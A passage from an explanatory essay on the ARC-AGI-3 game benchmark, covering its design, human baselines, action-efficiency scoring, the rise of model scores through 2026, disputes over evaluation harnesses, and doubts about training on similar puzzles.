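The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to remove as much of this familiarity as possible. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games made by an in-house studio. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and it changes only after the player acts. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five action keys and an undo key, and may be able to click on a square.

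The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers assumed only that players understand basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition. The private games are harder and work differently from the public ones, so tuning a system on the public games should help less on them. All official scores come from the semi-private set.

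To check that people could solve the games, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to try them in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished it. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that somebody solved each one, but individual players often failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of 14 finished the hardest.

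The games in ARC-AGI-3 have far fewer degrees of freedom than Dota 2. They last a few minutes, and the player has a handful of keys and at most 4,096 squares to click on. The main information hidden from the player is the rules. Yet when the benchmark launched in March 2026, almost seven years after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions, every leading model scored below 1%.

### Scoring by actions

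The score measures how few actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time, in keeping with Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level. (If the number of people is even, *h* is the higher of the two middle values.) An unfinished level scores zero. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think or run code for as long as it likes without lowering its score.

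Suppose the human median is 20 actions. A model that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64. A model that takes 40 actions scores 0.25, and one that takes 200 actions scores 0.01. A model that finds a ten-action shortcut would score 4, but the limit reduces this to 1.15. The paper's equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but the paper's text matches the formula above.

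Later levels count for more. If *S* is the score for level *l*, the score for a game is the smaller of

Σ(*l* × *S*) / Σ*l* and (sum of the completed levels' numbers) / Σ*l*

In a five-level game, each level is weighted by its number, and the weights add up to 15. If a model scores 1.15, 1, 0.64 and 0.25 on the first four levels and fails the fifth, its weighted average is (1.15 + 2 + 1.92 + 1) / 15, or 40%. The completed levels' share of the total weight is 10/15, or 67%. The game score is the lower of these two figures, 40%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

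A score of 25% can therefore mean that a model matched people at a quarter of the games and failed the rest, or that it finished every level with twice as many actions as a person. In April 2026, ARC Prize made the scoring more lenient by comparing models with the median person on each level instead of the second-best, and by letting level scores exceed 1. This raised scores by about half a percentage point, so it explains almost none of the later change in scores.

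### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives official scores for some of the leading models. The dates after March come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | Standard |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
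| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The *Standard* harness carries only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The *Provider Adapter* also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Its GPT-6 score of 99.95% matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores probably come from that harness too.

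Some models have hardly improved. On the same list, Grok 4.7 scores 10% and Inkling 2 Small, from November, scores 2.6%. Inkling 2 Small solves 82% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, so skill at those puzzles does not guarantee skill at the games.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two models that both scored under 0.5% with the Standard harness. The models often identified what a key did but not how it helped, so these early failures were not simply due to misreading the screen. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves how to rotate a container and pour paint, but never worked out that it should use these actions to copy a target picture.

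The models also kept mistaking new games for familiar ones, including *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Breakout*, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The mistake did no harm on that level, but the model built on it in the second and never recovered. Winning a level was therefore weak evidence that the model understood the game.

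### OpenAI's objection to the harness

In July, OpenAI pointed out that ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI argued that the model had to work out the game again on every turn, which doesn't happen in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Both keep the reasoning. When a conversation gets too long, they replace its older parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

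With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but this doesn't show which model was better, because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on those games was 7.8%.

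ARC Prize replied that giving every company the same minimal setup makes the comparison fair. It also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize reports results from both setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and plans to keep doing so.

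OpenAI's setup is better for testing whether a model can learn a new game. The human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next, and letting a model do the same gives it no information about the game. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can tell in advance which of its thoughts it will need, which is a useful but different skill. Memory made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score, which was 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at the no-reasoning setting and 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

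However, the harness can't explain the whole rise. The best score with the Standard harness alone went from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September.

### Writing the rules as a program

Some independent teams went further and built harnesses that tell the model how to approach a game. The best known, *Schema*, has the model write each game's rules as a program. Several teams used versions of this method, which works roughly as follows:

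1. The model tries some actions, and the harness records what happens.
2. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action.
3. The harness runs the program on everything recorded so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model corrects the program.
4. Once the predictions match, the model uses the program to search for a sequence of moves that should win.
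5. It plays those moves in the real game, and returns to step 2 if anything unexpected happens.

AlphaZero also searches ahead using exact rules, but its programmers supplied them. Here the model has to discover the rules by playing.

Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its announcement, as quoted by the forum user westurner. In each case, Schema ran one model or setting first, tried a stronger one on any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the totals. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the same games with ARC Prize's harness, so most of the improvement must come from Schema's method.

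Critics objected that Schema lets a program do the planning that the test is meant to measure. Only actions in the real game count, so the program can try a million moves in its own copy without penalty. This objection is fair about planning but weaker about learning, because a model that has written a correct program for an unfamiliar game after only a few real moves has worked out the game's rules.

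The bigger problem is that these scores come from the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several harnesses at 99% or 100%, but their makers reported the scores themselves and could study the games beforehand. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In an earlier experiment, it paid researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

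More general tools have caught up with the specialised ones. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports a score of 99.95% with its ordinary toolkit. Its harness keeps the game's history in a file and retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind this design, the approach used about a fifth as much billed text as Schema and a similar harness.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar, apparently without being told to. In the Standard harness, where it couldn't run code, it invented a shorthand for the state of each game and its own plans. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict how guards would move.

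### What the rise shows

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish the games. That prediction failed within six months. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The median counts only people who finished a level, so it is a higher standard than the typical player's performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

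The strong reading of the argument from games needs this kind of evidence. One model, which people also use for writing and programming, learned dozens of games without being retrained for each. Outsiders had designed the games and kept them secret. Measured by the number of actions it took, the model learned with about as much experience of each game as a person gets, or less.

The main doubt is how new the games were to Opus 5. It was developed after the format became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. No one outside the company knows whether it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It recognised the rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 at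 a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single weak result could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 at some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. If companies did train on thousands of lookalike games, the later scores would be more like the results of DeepMind's XLand agents, which could handle new games with familiar controls and physics. The scores would still show transfer, but to games more similar to the training games than their secrecy implies.

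The results partly support and partly undercut the critics of early 2026. Ying and colleagues had found models weakest at memory, planning and working out how a game behaves. A score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 requires all three, so current models would probably do much better at the slower games in AI GameStore, though only a rerun could confirm it. Togelius and colleagues attribute people's skill at new games to years of varied experience. Models trained on a huge range of text also have varied experience of a kind, so their success is compatible with that explanation, even though Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had often drawn the wrong lessons from games they knew.

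### What small turn-based games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test speed. A model can think for minutes before a move while nothing on the screen changes, but a delay that long would be disastrous in League of Legends. The model also receives each screen as text, so it doesn't need to recognise objects in a picture. AtariBench shows that models of early 2026 had trouble with both speed and vision, and they misread motion even when the game waited for them.

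The games are also short and predictable. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, compared with tens of hours for *Pokémon FireRed*. ARC Prize notes that the rules and goals are fixed and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. This suits the method of writing the rules as a program, because one wrong prediction proves the program wrong. A wrong prediction proves much less in poker, because the cards are dealt at random and an opponent may be bluffing. The games also have no opponents who study a player's habits, as the amateur who beat KataGo did.

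The score doesn't account for cost either. The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Togelius's test would cover most of what is missing. To win the top 100 games on Steam, an agent would have to see moving pictures, react in time, beat human opponents in some of the games, and remember what it learned at the start of a game 30 hours later.
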